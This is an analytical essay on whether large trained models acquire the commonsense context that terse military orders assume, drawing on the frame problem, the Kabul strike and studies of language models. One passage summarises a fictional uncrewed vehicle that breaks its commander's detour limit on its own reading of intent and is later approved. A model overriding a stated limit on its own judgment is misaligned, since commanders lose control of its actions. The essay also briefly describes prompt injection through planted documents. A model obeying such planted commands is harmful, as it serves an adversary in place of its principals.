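# Whether large learned models acquire commonsense context from training data

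## Commonsense context and why orders depend on it

Commonsense context is the background of facts, norms and purposes that people take for granted and so leave out of what they say. Military orders rely heavily on it. Critics of military autonomy say that machines lack this background, and the usual reply is that models trained on vast amounts of text and sensor data absorb it without anyone writing it down. In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed ground vehicle stands loaded at a supply point, and a sergeant tells it, "Take the water to Second Platoon by the north road before dark."

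The sentence leaves out most of what the job requires. The vehicle needs physical knowledge, such as that water is heavy and surges in a half-full tank when the vehicle brakes, and that a ford that was knee-deep yesterday may be too deep after a night of rain. It also needs social knowledge, such as that it should not force a family with a handcart into the ditch and should let an ambulance past. It needs to know the sergeant's purpose, because he could have said "before dark" for at least two reasons. If the road is dangerous at night, a vehicle that is running late should turn back, but if the platoon has run out of water, the vehicle should keep going. Finally, it needs local facts, such as that the platoon moved two kilometres east at noon and that "the water" is the trailer behind the cookhouse, not the pallet of bottles next to it.

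This context comes from more than one source. The fact that water spills holds everywhere and at all times, so a large body of training data could well contain it. Nobody can train a model in advance on the fact that Second Platoon moved at noon, so the vehicle has to get that from a message or from finding the position empty. Training could still supply the general knowledge that platoons move and that an empty position is a reason to ask.

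### Orders and intent

People can speak this way because listeners fill in what is left unsaid. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone writes that speakers rely heavily on context: the surroundings they can both see, the culture they share and what they said earlier. He borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A reader who is told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks concludes that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. The three statements don't specify that difference. A programmer has to spell out all such assumptions for a computer.

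Armed forces fall somewhere between the two. They reduce ambiguity by drilling soldiers in set formats for orders and in reading messages back, but they rely on common training for the rest. *Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's doctrine for commanders, says an order should be brief, giving subordinates what they need for the mission "and nothing more". An inexperienced team needs more detail than a seasoned one, so how short an order can be depends on who receives it. Anyone who gives a machine the water order in the words they would use with a seasoned corporal has assumed that the machine knows what the corporal knows.

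When detailed orders don't cover a situation, subordinates act on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian definition of intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". (Method here means what the force as a whole has to accomplish, not how each unit should do it.) For the water run, it would be enough to say that Second Platoon has to hold the ridge until morning and needs drinking water to do it. A driver who knows that and finds the bridge down can take another track and still serve the order's purpose.

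Hepworth and colleagues consider whether machines can meet each principle of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Their verdicts, taken from a 2020 work by Bunker, are yes for risk acceptance, no for mutual trust, and "Yes and No" for commander's intent, orders, shared understanding and initiative. Part of their explanation is that broad missions imply actions that require a wider understanding than the order itself provides.

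The paper also includes a story, labelled as fictional, about an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. The vehicle goes ahead anyway, because the commander wanted the soldier alive, under cover and without delay. The commander later approves. The story is not evidence about machines, and the paper does not present it as evidence, but it illustrates the difficulty well. The vehicle has to know that a commander would waive the 5 per cent limit in a radio dead zone with a life at stake, but would not waive some other limits, and the order does not specify which limits can be waived.

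Implicit intent is a purpose or limit that a commander expects others to respect without stating it. Freestone's example, from Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, is that "taking casualties during a mission should be avoided", which nobody writes into an order for a water run. In the passage he quotes, they add that a common education, history and mindset may let more intents go unstated, and that people from different backgrounds may hold different implicit intents, sometimes with bad results. Freestone concludes that neither a machine nor a human can extract an implicit intent from the command alone. The receiver must already know it or find it in the surrounding context. Schadd and colleagues are discussing planning software that tries out courses of action in a simulated war game, and they write that someone still has to program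 the commander's intent into it by hand.

### The frame problem in logic

AI researchers ran into a narrow version of this difficulty long before anyone trained a language model. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in mathematical logic, and they found that the obvious caused the trouble. The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

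- If someone paints object x in colour c, then x has colour c afterwards.
- If someone moves object x to place p, then x is at p afterwards.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that A is now blue and in the garden. Suppose a program has only two rules, that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving it puts it in the new place. The program can prove that A is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules do not exclude the possibility that moving A changed its colour. The programmer has to add frame axioms, formulae that state what an action does not change. This example needs two: moving an object preserves its colour, and painting it preserves its position.

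M actions and N properties make M×N pairs. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so almost every pair needs its own axiom to state this. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need close to 100,000 axioms.

The natural remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a formula to a classical theory can add conclusions but never withdraw one. A programmer who later remembers that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour needs to withdraw the conclusion that the colour stayed the same. Researchers therefore built logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but these had problems too. In the Yale shooting problem of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and fires, and a naive form of the default rule allows the conclusion that the gun became unloaded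 during the wait.

Later formalisms avoid this. One uses a single formula per property, under which the property holds after an action exactly when either the action brought it about or it held before and the action did not end it. This takes about N formulae instead of nearly M×N. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Solving the frame problem in logic does not help a system that reasons some other way. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, reports that models sometimes lose track of an object's state or miss an action's indirect effects, and it links these errors to the frame problem and closely related problems.

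### The frame problem as a question of relevance

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a wider puzzle, with no agreed solution, about how an agent picks out what matters in a situation without examining everything that doesn't. The Encyclopedia's example is a robot that stores its knowledge as a long list of sentences and takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The cup's location changes, but the room temperature and the tea-pot's location don't. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. One engineering strategy is to update only the facts that the task directly concerns, but the robot would then miss the change in the spoon's location. Checking every sentence would catch it, but seems to require far too much computation for a robot that knows as much as a person does.

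The designer also cannot mark the relevant facts in advance, because relevance depends on context. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to know about the patch of shelf where the cup stood. Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising the context raises the same question of which facts are relevant. Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant. Fast retrieval does not solve this problem, because although a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, someone must first think to look them up together. Drew McDermott replied that people miss consequences too, as novice chess players do, which suggests that a machine could manage with a rough cut-off. Fodor answered that this leaves open where the cut-off should fall.

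For example, the vehicle might pass a parked lorry, three goats, a row of shuttered shops and a man mending a fence on the north road. The shutters may be the most important thing in view if shopkeepers in that town close up when they expect shelling.

Dreyfus and Fodor were criticizing machines that store explicit sentences, which a trained neural network does not do. Whether the problem also applies to neural networks is disputed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests language models on a version of it. The prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to decide which of them affect the route to the library. The prompt then closes a path near the café and adds a train journey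 to a museum, so the train delays become relevant.

Oka ran thirteen model configurations five times each, scored the answers out of 60, and found that several commercial models scored consistently high while the open-source models, all small, varied. This is weak evidence on the puzzle itself, because ten facts are few enough to check one by one, and whoever wrote the list had already done most of the selecting that a vehicle on a road would have to do itself.

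### What a large learned model is

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as statements in formal logic. Its staff entered millions of statements over the following decades without reaching the general common sense he wanted.

Large learned models get whatever background they have from training data instead. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by repeatedly correcting them against example data. Large language models, which work on text, have billions of parameters and are trained on massive collections of writing, as *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) describes.

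In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict missing or following parts of its data. With text, this works roughly as follows. The computer feeds in a stretch of writing, such as "the driver filled the tank with", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The computer then calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The computer adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process through more text than any person could read. Nobody has to label anything as a fact, a norm or a purpose. The question is whether the model learns such things anyway because they help it predict.

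Developers then usually train the model further on narrower material and freeze its parameters before anyone uses it. After that, new information, such as the platoon's move at noon, has to come from the model's current input.

Text data is anything written, such as web pages, books, forum posts, repair manuals, program code and transcripts of speech. Sensor data is what instruments record, such as photographs, video, sound, radar returns and laser range scans. It also includes logs from robots and cars that pair each camera image with what the arm or the steering wheel did next. Models can be trained to predict sensor data too, with a hidden patch of an image or the next moment of a video as the target instead of the next word. The two kinds of data have different gaps. Text leaves out what nobody thought worth writing down. A car's camera records a puddle whether or not anyone would mention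 it, but not why the driver steered round it.

There are three views on what this training achieves. Some critics hold that a trained model cannot interpret context, because statistical patterns in records of human life are no substitute for understanding the situation at hand. Others hold that models absorb the background from their data, so nobody needs to write it down for them. An intermediate view is that models hold much of the knowledge but apply it unreliably. For example, a model that can explain why a loaded vehicle should keep off a weak bridge may still plan a route across one.

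## The case that trained models cannot read context

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column for the magazine Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Denning and the defence analyst John Arquilla conclude that machines, including neural networks, "cannot sense or read context". They think this limitation follows from how engineers build machines, so a better model of the same kind would still have it.

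The column predates current models. It mentions language models once, as systems whose fluent text "on closer inspection makes little sense". Few people would now write that about the leading models. The column's argument doesn't depend on that remark, because it is about trained neural networks in general.

### Denning and Arquilla's argument

Denning and Arquilla start from what they call, following philosophers, a "background of obviousness", which people absorb from the practices, stories and beliefs of a community. They argue that because nobody ever states this background, nobody can write it down as rules, so a machine does not have it. Their evidence is the history of expert systems, programs from the late 1970s onwards that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as medical diagnosis and machine repair. Some were very competent, but by Denning and Arquilla's account none reached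 the level of a human expert. They accept Hubert Dreyfus's explanation that experts do not work from rules they could recite, and that even those who can recite some cannot say how they tell when a rule applies.

This is a good argument against writing the background down by hand, but it has a gap when applied to a trained model, which may pick up from examples what nobody can state as a rule. No manual covers how close to stand to a stranger in a queue, but a few thousand hours of street video would show it. Denning and Arquilla also argue that empathy and compassion grow out of the background, and they are right that no one has built a machine with either. But while the vehicle on the water run has to know that it should not push a family with a handcart into the ditch, it can give way to them without caring about them.

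Proponents of this view anticipate the reply that a neural network learns its own rules. They answer that these rules become fixed once training ends, and that adapting the network to a new situation would mean retraining it on data from that situation, which takes far too long in the middle of an operation. The parameters do stay fixed, but a model can still adjust its behaviour using new information in its current input (in-context learning), such as a message that Second Platoon has moved. The objection is much stronger against an image classifier, which receives only a picture, so nobody can tell it that the situation has changed.

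Denning and Arquilla also write that the common assumption that training in one context carries over to another "is wrong". Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which people use it. *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay cited in their column, gives some evidence from machine vision. People cope well with dirt on a lens, electrical noise or missing parts of an image. A model trained on one such distortion can match or beat people on that distortion, but it gets no better at the others.

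The claim is too strong as a general law. A network that could not transfer what it learned would fail on every picture it had not already seen, so the question is how far a new case can differ from the training data before the network fails. It is also unclear what counts as one context. A model trained only on driving logs from one city has never encountered the next city. Few subjects are new to a model trained on a large share of public writing, although the conditions in a particular valley on a particular night still would be.

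Finally, Denning and Arquilla say that a network cannot detect that someone is using it improperly and warn the user. They infer this from the claim that networks cannot read context, so as written it is not further evidence for that claim. Jatho and Kroll give an independent reason, which is that in a situation unlike any in the training data, the system may have learned no pattern that fits and "will give guidance nonetheless".

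The arithmetic of an ordinary classifier shows how this happens. The network computes a score z for each category it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a classifier knows only tanks, lorries and buses, and someone shows it a haystack. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the output is about 94 per cent tank, 5 per cent lorry and 2 per cent bus (rounded). A gunner who sees only these figures cannot tell whether the object is a haystack or a real tank. The formula does not check for unfamiliar inputs, though engineers can add a separate check.

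Language models are not limited in this way, because they can write "I don't know which trailer you mean". Whether they do so when they should has to be measured, because the formula alone does not determine it.

Denning and Arquilla also make an argument about hardware. They say that anything a machine needs to know sits in local data stored for fast retrieval, which makes the machine fast but leaves it without any sense of context. That describes a database lookup, but it does not fit neural networks very well, because they spread what they have learned over many parameters, each of which affects many different outputs.

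They advise pairing people with machines, with people doing the tasks that require awareness of context and machines doing the tasks that engineers can automate. They also advise testing every system under the conditions in which it will operate. The testing advice is sound whichever view of context is right. The division of labour is harder to apply to the water run, where steering and judging what to do about the handcart are one task and the sergeant is ten kilometres away.

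### The Kabul drone strike

Denning and Arquilla's main example is the American drone strike of 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In their account, a "signature algorithm", software that looks for movements typical of combatants, tagged a car approaching Kabul airport as a likely suicide bomber. The operator had doubts about the car but no time to resolve them, and authorized the strike. They write that "effectively, the algorithm's 'judgment' determined the outcome," but give no source for the algorithm.

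The official findings differ. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The published summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), says the strike killed three men and seven children. It attributes the mistaken assessment mainly to how people interpreted intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants over eight hours. It cites execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns as causes, and does not mention an algorithm. It also says those involved believed they faced an imminent threat. This fits poorly with an operator in doubt, although a one-page summary could easily omit one person's hesitation.

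General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, described the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla drove into a compound that the military associated with the militant group ISIS-K and was watching with up to six drones. McKenzie said the military selected the car because of its movements there. The strike cell, the team in charge of the operation, followed the car all day and fired at 4:53 p.m., when it had backed into another compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it ever came.

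McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but he also cited extreme time pressure. Said thought eight hours was too short for the analysis that might have caught the error. Neither account matches the column's "very short decision window".

There is no public evidence that an algorithm determined the decision. The full report is secret, and software may have helped sort the video or the intercepts. But in every published account, people chose the car and decided what its movements meant.

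The team got the context badly wrong. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists the signs the team took as confirmation. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, received a laptop bag from his boss, and the team linked it to intelligence about how ISIS had attacked the airport three days earlier. He filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was erratic, and the team took the containers for explosives. He stopped at the office of the American aid organization that employed him, and the team apparently did not know what the building was. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said concluded that the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car.

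The example therefore weakens the column's argument. Denning and Arquilla want people to handle context because people are good at it, but here a room full of trained people watched a man carry water for his family and mistook it for a bomb plot. A model would not necessarily have done better. One trained on enough writing about Afghanistan might well contain the facts that Corollas are everywhere and that taps run dry. Given the same reports of imminent attacks, in which a white Corolla kept coming up, it might still have drawn the same conclusion. No amount of general training would reliably reveal who owned the office, so someone had to give that information to whoever was deciding, human or machine.

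Jatho and Kroll describe a case in which a machine did contribute. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's original tracking number to a distant fighter. When someone asked what the contact with that number was doing, the operator correctly answered that it was a fighter and was descending, which contributed to the decision to fire. The crew still used the number to mean the airliner, and the software had no representation of what they meant. This was a failure of shared context, but engineers programmed Aegis by hand, so it tells us little about what training can achieve.

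### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Denning and Arquilla also appeal to the frame problem, which they say has no good solution. They describe it as the tendency of AI systems to make mistakes in a new context. That is closer to distribution shift than to either the technical version of the frame problem or the version about relevance. The encyclopedia entry they cite calls the technical version more or less solved. The relevance version would help their case, and Dreyfus had an actual argument for it.

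Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, illustrates the problem with a bet on a racehorse. A bettor considers the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's training. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a programmer could turn such factors into data and supply a complete set of rules, or "frame", for handling them. Dreyfus pointed out that the horse's allergies, the state of the track and the jockey's mood can matter as well. The programmer can add them, but an allergy matters only in some races, so the program needs a rule for when to consider allergies. To apply that rule, it must recognize the kind of race. The features that reveal this depend on the wider situation, so the program needs another rule to identify them. Each added rule requires a further rule for when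 it applies, which Dreyfus called "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

The argument assumes that the program consults a rule to find out what is relevant, which a neural network does not do. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, the network calculates for each word how much weight to give each of the words before it. This calculation uses numbers set during training and stops after a fixed number of layers. The network never has to choose a rule for choosing rules, so the regress in Dreyfus's form does not start.

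That leaves open whether the weights are correct. On the north road, a model might attend to the closed shutters when its input also mentions shelling and ignore them otherwise, which is what a good driver would do. The design does not guarantee that it will do so in a town unlike any in its training data.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the frame problem applies to neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that it arises in them too, though both works predate today's language models and could not have tested the claim on them. The encyclopedia adds that the problem owes much of its philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking is computation over representations, which others have attacked. The problem could plausibly survive in at least one way, because Fodor's point that anything might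 turn out to be relevant does not depend on storing facts as sentences. A network choosing a route may have learned a good deal about weak bridges, but that learning affects the route only if something in the input activates it, and nobody can list in advance everything that should.

Michael Wheeler is more hopeful about machines. He thinks the frame problem comes from treating the mind as a store of representations apart from the world, and that robots which react directly to their surroundings, like those Rodney Brooks built from the 1980s, are a promising approach. Dreyfus partly agreed, but objected that Brooks's robots respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and miss changes in what those features mean. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience leaves "a repertoire of attractors", stable patterns of activity that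 the brain settles into and that sort its possible responses.

Freeman's model is much more like a trained network than a rule book, since experience has shaped it and it contains no list of facts. A follower of Dreyfus who wants to exclude language models therefore needs a further argument. It could come from Dreyfus's philosophy, which Crease traces to Martin Heidegger and which holds that people first know the world by living and acting in it, and form theories about it later. On that view, a model trained on text has learned from the theories without having lived in the world. This objection is serious, but it applies only to a kind of training data. It has less force against a robot that learns from its own movements, so it does not show that the task is impossible for a machine. Dreyfus also says that familiarity with how things behave lets people step back and work out what is relevant,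 but the Encyclopedia observes that he does not explain how. As long as nobody can explain how people do this, it is hard to be confident that a network cannot.

### Freestone's argument from language

Freestone, in a paper for the Australian Army from mid-2025 or later, approaches the question through the language people use to give orders. Natural languages depend on shared context, and he argues that they also tolerate ambiguity because they evolved among people who were partly cooperating and partly competing. Programming languages exist only to tell machines what to do, and their designers exclude ambiguity. From the 1960s, many programmers hoped that the two would converge until anyone could program a computer in plain English, but this did not happen. Freestone finds that commentators mostly blamed ambiguity, followed by ordinary language's dependence on context.

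Freestone thinks large language models have only moved the obstacle they appear to have removed. He is concerned with agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks through other software. Before acting, an agent has to turn the user's loose wording into an explicit command, such as a line of code or a form with fixed fields. Freestone imagines a user who asks for a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7, economy". The booking system needs a date, but "next Wednesday" could mean this week's or the following week's, so the agent must guess or ask. Converting a military order in this way may lose the commander's intent.

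Freestone's argument depends on his claim that nobody, human or machine, can get an implicit intent from an order's wording. Such intents "must already be known", he writes, or be present in the context. The first possibility weakens his case more than he seems to notice. If a corporal cannot get the intent from the words either, then the corporal and the machine differ in what each knew before the order came. People who think that models absorb the background from their data claim that a trained model already knows it by the time anyone gives an order. Freestone's argument shows where the missing knowledge has to be, but he would need evidence about models to show that they lack it.

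He says that language models lack the context to interpret many messages, and cites sources including a 2024 study of language comprehension by Dentella and colleagues, among them the AI critic Gary Marcus. But he concedes that an agent fine-tuned (trained further) on military tasks, jargon and doctrine would be more likely to interpret commands correctly. He also says that continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from its users after deployment, would give it access to "otherwise unavailable context and tacit assumptions", though he regards this as not yet possible and warns that it would bring risks of its own. These concessions suggest he thinks that machines lack context at present, which is a weaker claim than Denning and Arquilla's.

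Two of Freestone's other objections would hold even if a model knew everything a corporal knows. One is that an agent has no place in a system of obligation and punishment, since no one can court-martial it. The other is that a language model receives both instructions and information as text, so an adversary can plant a command in a document the model will read, an attack known as prompt injection. A driver who finds a roadside board reading "all vehicles turn back" wonders who put it there. Knowing who has the authority to give an order is part of the context of every order. This second objection is Freestone's best reason to doubt that a well-read model would make a safe subordinate.

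### What would refute it

Denning and Arquilla come close to proposing a test of their claim. They ask whether a machine can detect a change in its environment and notify the operator, and whether it can read context in real time and adapt its recommendations. A system that repeatedly did both in settings its developers had not prepared it for would refute their claim as stated. One success in a familiar setting would not refute it, because they already accept that a machine can work well where people have trained and tested it.

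Freestone does not say what would change his mind, but his concessions imply a test of his claim that agents lack context. A researcher could give the same terse orders to an agent and to trained soldiers, and compare how often each respected limits that the orders left out. If the agent matched the soldiers, he could no longer say that it lacked the context. His advice to the Army would still stand, because he wants safeguards that over-compensate for the weaknesses of natural language, and says that merely equalling the risk that armies tolerate between humans "would be problematic".

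## The case that models absorb background knowledge from their data

People who think models absorb commonsense context argue that training rewards it, because knowing how the world works helps a model predict its training data.

### How prediction rewards background knowledge

Take the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, so it ...", which continues with "melted" in the training text. Early in training the model might give "melted" a probability p of 0.02, and later 0.6. The penalty −log p, or loss, then falls. With natural logarithms, which measure it in nats, the two values are:

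- −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91 nats
- −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 nats

Raising the probability of "melted" from 0.02 to 0.6 lowers the loss on that word by 3.4 nats. The computer finds parameter changes that do this by calculating how the loss responds to each parameter. The model's last step turns a score for each candidate word into a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score for "melted" is p − 1, where p is the probability of "melted". The slope is −0.98 when p is 0.02 and −0.4 when p is 0.6, so the correction is strongest when the model gave the actual word a low probability.

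A model could reach 0.6 in several ways. It could memorize the sentence. It could learn that "melted" often appears near "ice cream", which would also make it predict "melted" after "She put the ice cream in the freezer, so it ...". Or its parameters could encode something like "heat melts frozen food". That would also lower the loss on sentences about butter on a dashboard or chocolate in a trouser pocket. A model cannot store every sentence it trains on, so a change that helps with thousands of sentences is more useful than one that helps with a single sentence. This is the main reason to expect general knowledge to emerge from training that wasn't designed to teach it.

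However, training does not favor all background knowledge equally. The association between "ice cream" and "melted" is right most of the time, so knowledge about heat improves predictions only when the association fails. Rare facts help even less. A fact that saves 3.4 nats on one word in a million lowers the average loss by 0.0000034 nats per word. A model may never learn such a fact, even if it matters a great deal to someone driving a loaded vehicle across a ford.

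For the model to use such knowledge, the earlier mentions of the sun and the ice cream have to affect its prediction of the word after "it". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how this works in a transformer. The model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which at first carries information only about that word. In each layer, the model updates every embedding with information from earlier words. By the last layer, the embedding for "it" can reflect that the word refers to something frozen that has been in the sun, and the model uses that embedding to predict the next word.

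Prediction works similarly for video. A model is given a few seconds of a cup sliding towards the edge of a table and has to produce the next frames. Its loss depends on how much its frames differ from the recorded ones. Predicting that the cup hangs in the air gives a higher loss than predicting that it falls, so training favours models that encode falling, even though nobody has labelled gravity. However, most of the picture is wall and table, so a model can do fairly well by predicting that nothing moves.

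A model trained on driving data has to predict what the driver did. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars and the driver brakes, encoding that children run after balls helps the model predict the braking, even if no child appears in the recording. But the car in front may also have its brake lights on, and a model can predict the braking from those lights without encoding anything about children. The loss is the same in both cases if the predictions are the same.

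### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a well-known version of this argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He was responding to Patel's suggestion that a system trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever conceded that this prediction is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding the things in the world that produce them.

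A model that predicts text better can store it in less space, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a word to which the model gives probability p. "Melted" takes about 5.6 bits at a probability of 0.02 and 0.7 bits at 0.6. Sutskever further claims that a model can keep improving only by capturing whatever generated the text. People write most text, and he thinks that their thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things "could be deduced from next-token prediction".

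If this argument is right, it applies to norms and purposes as well as physics. People often write about why someone did something and whether they should have. A model that predicts the text of a soldier's memoir well must have learned something about why a driver would turn back before dark.

The weak point in the argument that predicting text well requires background knowledge is the word "well". A sufficiently good predictor would have to capture the relevant facts, but every real model predicts imperfectly, and we cannot infer from the argument which facts it has captured. Two models with the same average loss could differ in whether they encode that liquid surges in a half-full tank.

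Sutskever has become more cautious about this. In a second interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows much less but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes models make. He also said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, and wondered whether some mistakes occur where the data happens to give little support. This is close to the intermediate view that models have the knowledge but do not use it reliably.

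Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on the training objective. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue directly from behaviour that language models have beliefs and desires, because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein instead check whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for mental representation. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as acting on beliefs and desires. For the water run, something inside the model must correspond to the bridge being weak and must affect the route, whether or not it counts as a belief.

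### Oka's test of relevance

If models absorb background knowledge, they should be able to pick out what matters in a situation, which is the relevance version of the frame problem. Oka tried to measure this directly in 2025 with a test that includes ten facts about a city and a user who wants to get to the library.

The model has to propose a route with reasons and then revise it when the situation changes, without any worked examples to follow. Oka had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria:

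- selection of relevant information
- building and updating a model of the situation
- logical consistency
- adaptability
- optimization of the route
- clarity of explanation

OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60 over its five runs. GPT-4o averaged 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine open-source configurations, all with about four billion parameters or fewer, averaged between 0 and 28. On the selection criterion alone, o3 scored 9 or 10 in every run and the other three commercial models scored 7 to 9. The four commercial models are now more than a year old, and their successors would probably do better.

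GPT-4o, the only rater, was also one of the models under test. Oka numbered the answers to hide which model had written them, and GPT-4o did not rank its own answers first. But a rater and a subject that learned from similar data may share blind spots, and no person checked the scores or took the test for comparison. The small models' low scores are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters averaged 5.4 in its raw form and 27.8 after its developer trained it further to follow instructions. That extra training probably taught it little about broken-down cars and ice cream, so the raw model more likely had some of the relevant knowledge but did not treat the prompt as a question to answer.

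The prompt also gives no map, so nobody can tell whether the apartment building that might collapse is on the way to the library or on the other side of the city. A good answer can at most advise the user to keep away from the building if it is nearby. The test therefore measures whether a model knows what kinds of facts usually affect a journey. That knowledge is part of commonsense context, and the commercial models mostly had it.

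This test is much less informative about whether a model can recognize what is relevant while acting, because the prompt includes an instruction to sort the facts that matter from those that don't. The vehicle on the north road gets no such instruction. While tracking potholes and goats, it would also have to treat the closed shutters as worth considering, and decide when to stop considering them and drive. A closer test would give a model the delivery order and the camera feed, without mentioning the shops, and check whether it slowed down or asked.

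### Evidence from inside models

A model's answers alone cannot settle whether it represents facts about the world, because it could have memorized similar answers. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numbers inside a network while it runs. In their 2026 survey, Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies showing that a different internal state would have produced a different output, as representation requires. They also cite studies of colour and direction which found that internal states are structured like the things they stand for. For colour, this would mean, for example, that the states for red and orange are closer together than those for red and blue.

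Proponents' main example is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues with the board game Othello. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Othello has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorized them, so they looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They used probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had developed probing on image networks and used it to find grammatical features such as number and tense in language models. In the Othello experiment, the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

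Whether the Othello result counts as representation depends partly on the definition. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if, given that state and normal background conditions, the probability that it is true is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. The Othello result easily meets the weaker standard but arguably falls just short of Dretske's, although some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

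Probes also can't show that a network uses a fact, only that the fact can be extracted from its activity. Studies of how outputs depend on internal states can test whether the network uses it. If researchers change the part of the activity that represents a square and the model's moves change to match, the model is using that part.

The Othello result is good evidence against the idea that next-word training can only produce surface associations between words. Nobody told the model that there was a board, but it built something like one because that helped it predict moves. The result is weaker evidence about common sense, because Othello transcripts list every move, and the moves fully determine the position. In ordinary writing, people leave out most of what happened and nearly all of what they expect the reader to know. An experiment closer to the water order would delete from the transcripts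 every move that a good player would consider obvious, then test whether a model could still recover the board.

### Reporting bias

The main objection to the absorption view is that text tends to mention the unusual and omit the obvious, so word frequencies misstate the world. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), measured this effect in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed" (2,843,529 times versus 725,034), although people breathe far more often than they murder. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time".

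They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. There were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Dividing mentions by crashes gives roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than 3 per motorcycle crash. (The comparison is loose, since the text is not all from one country or year.)

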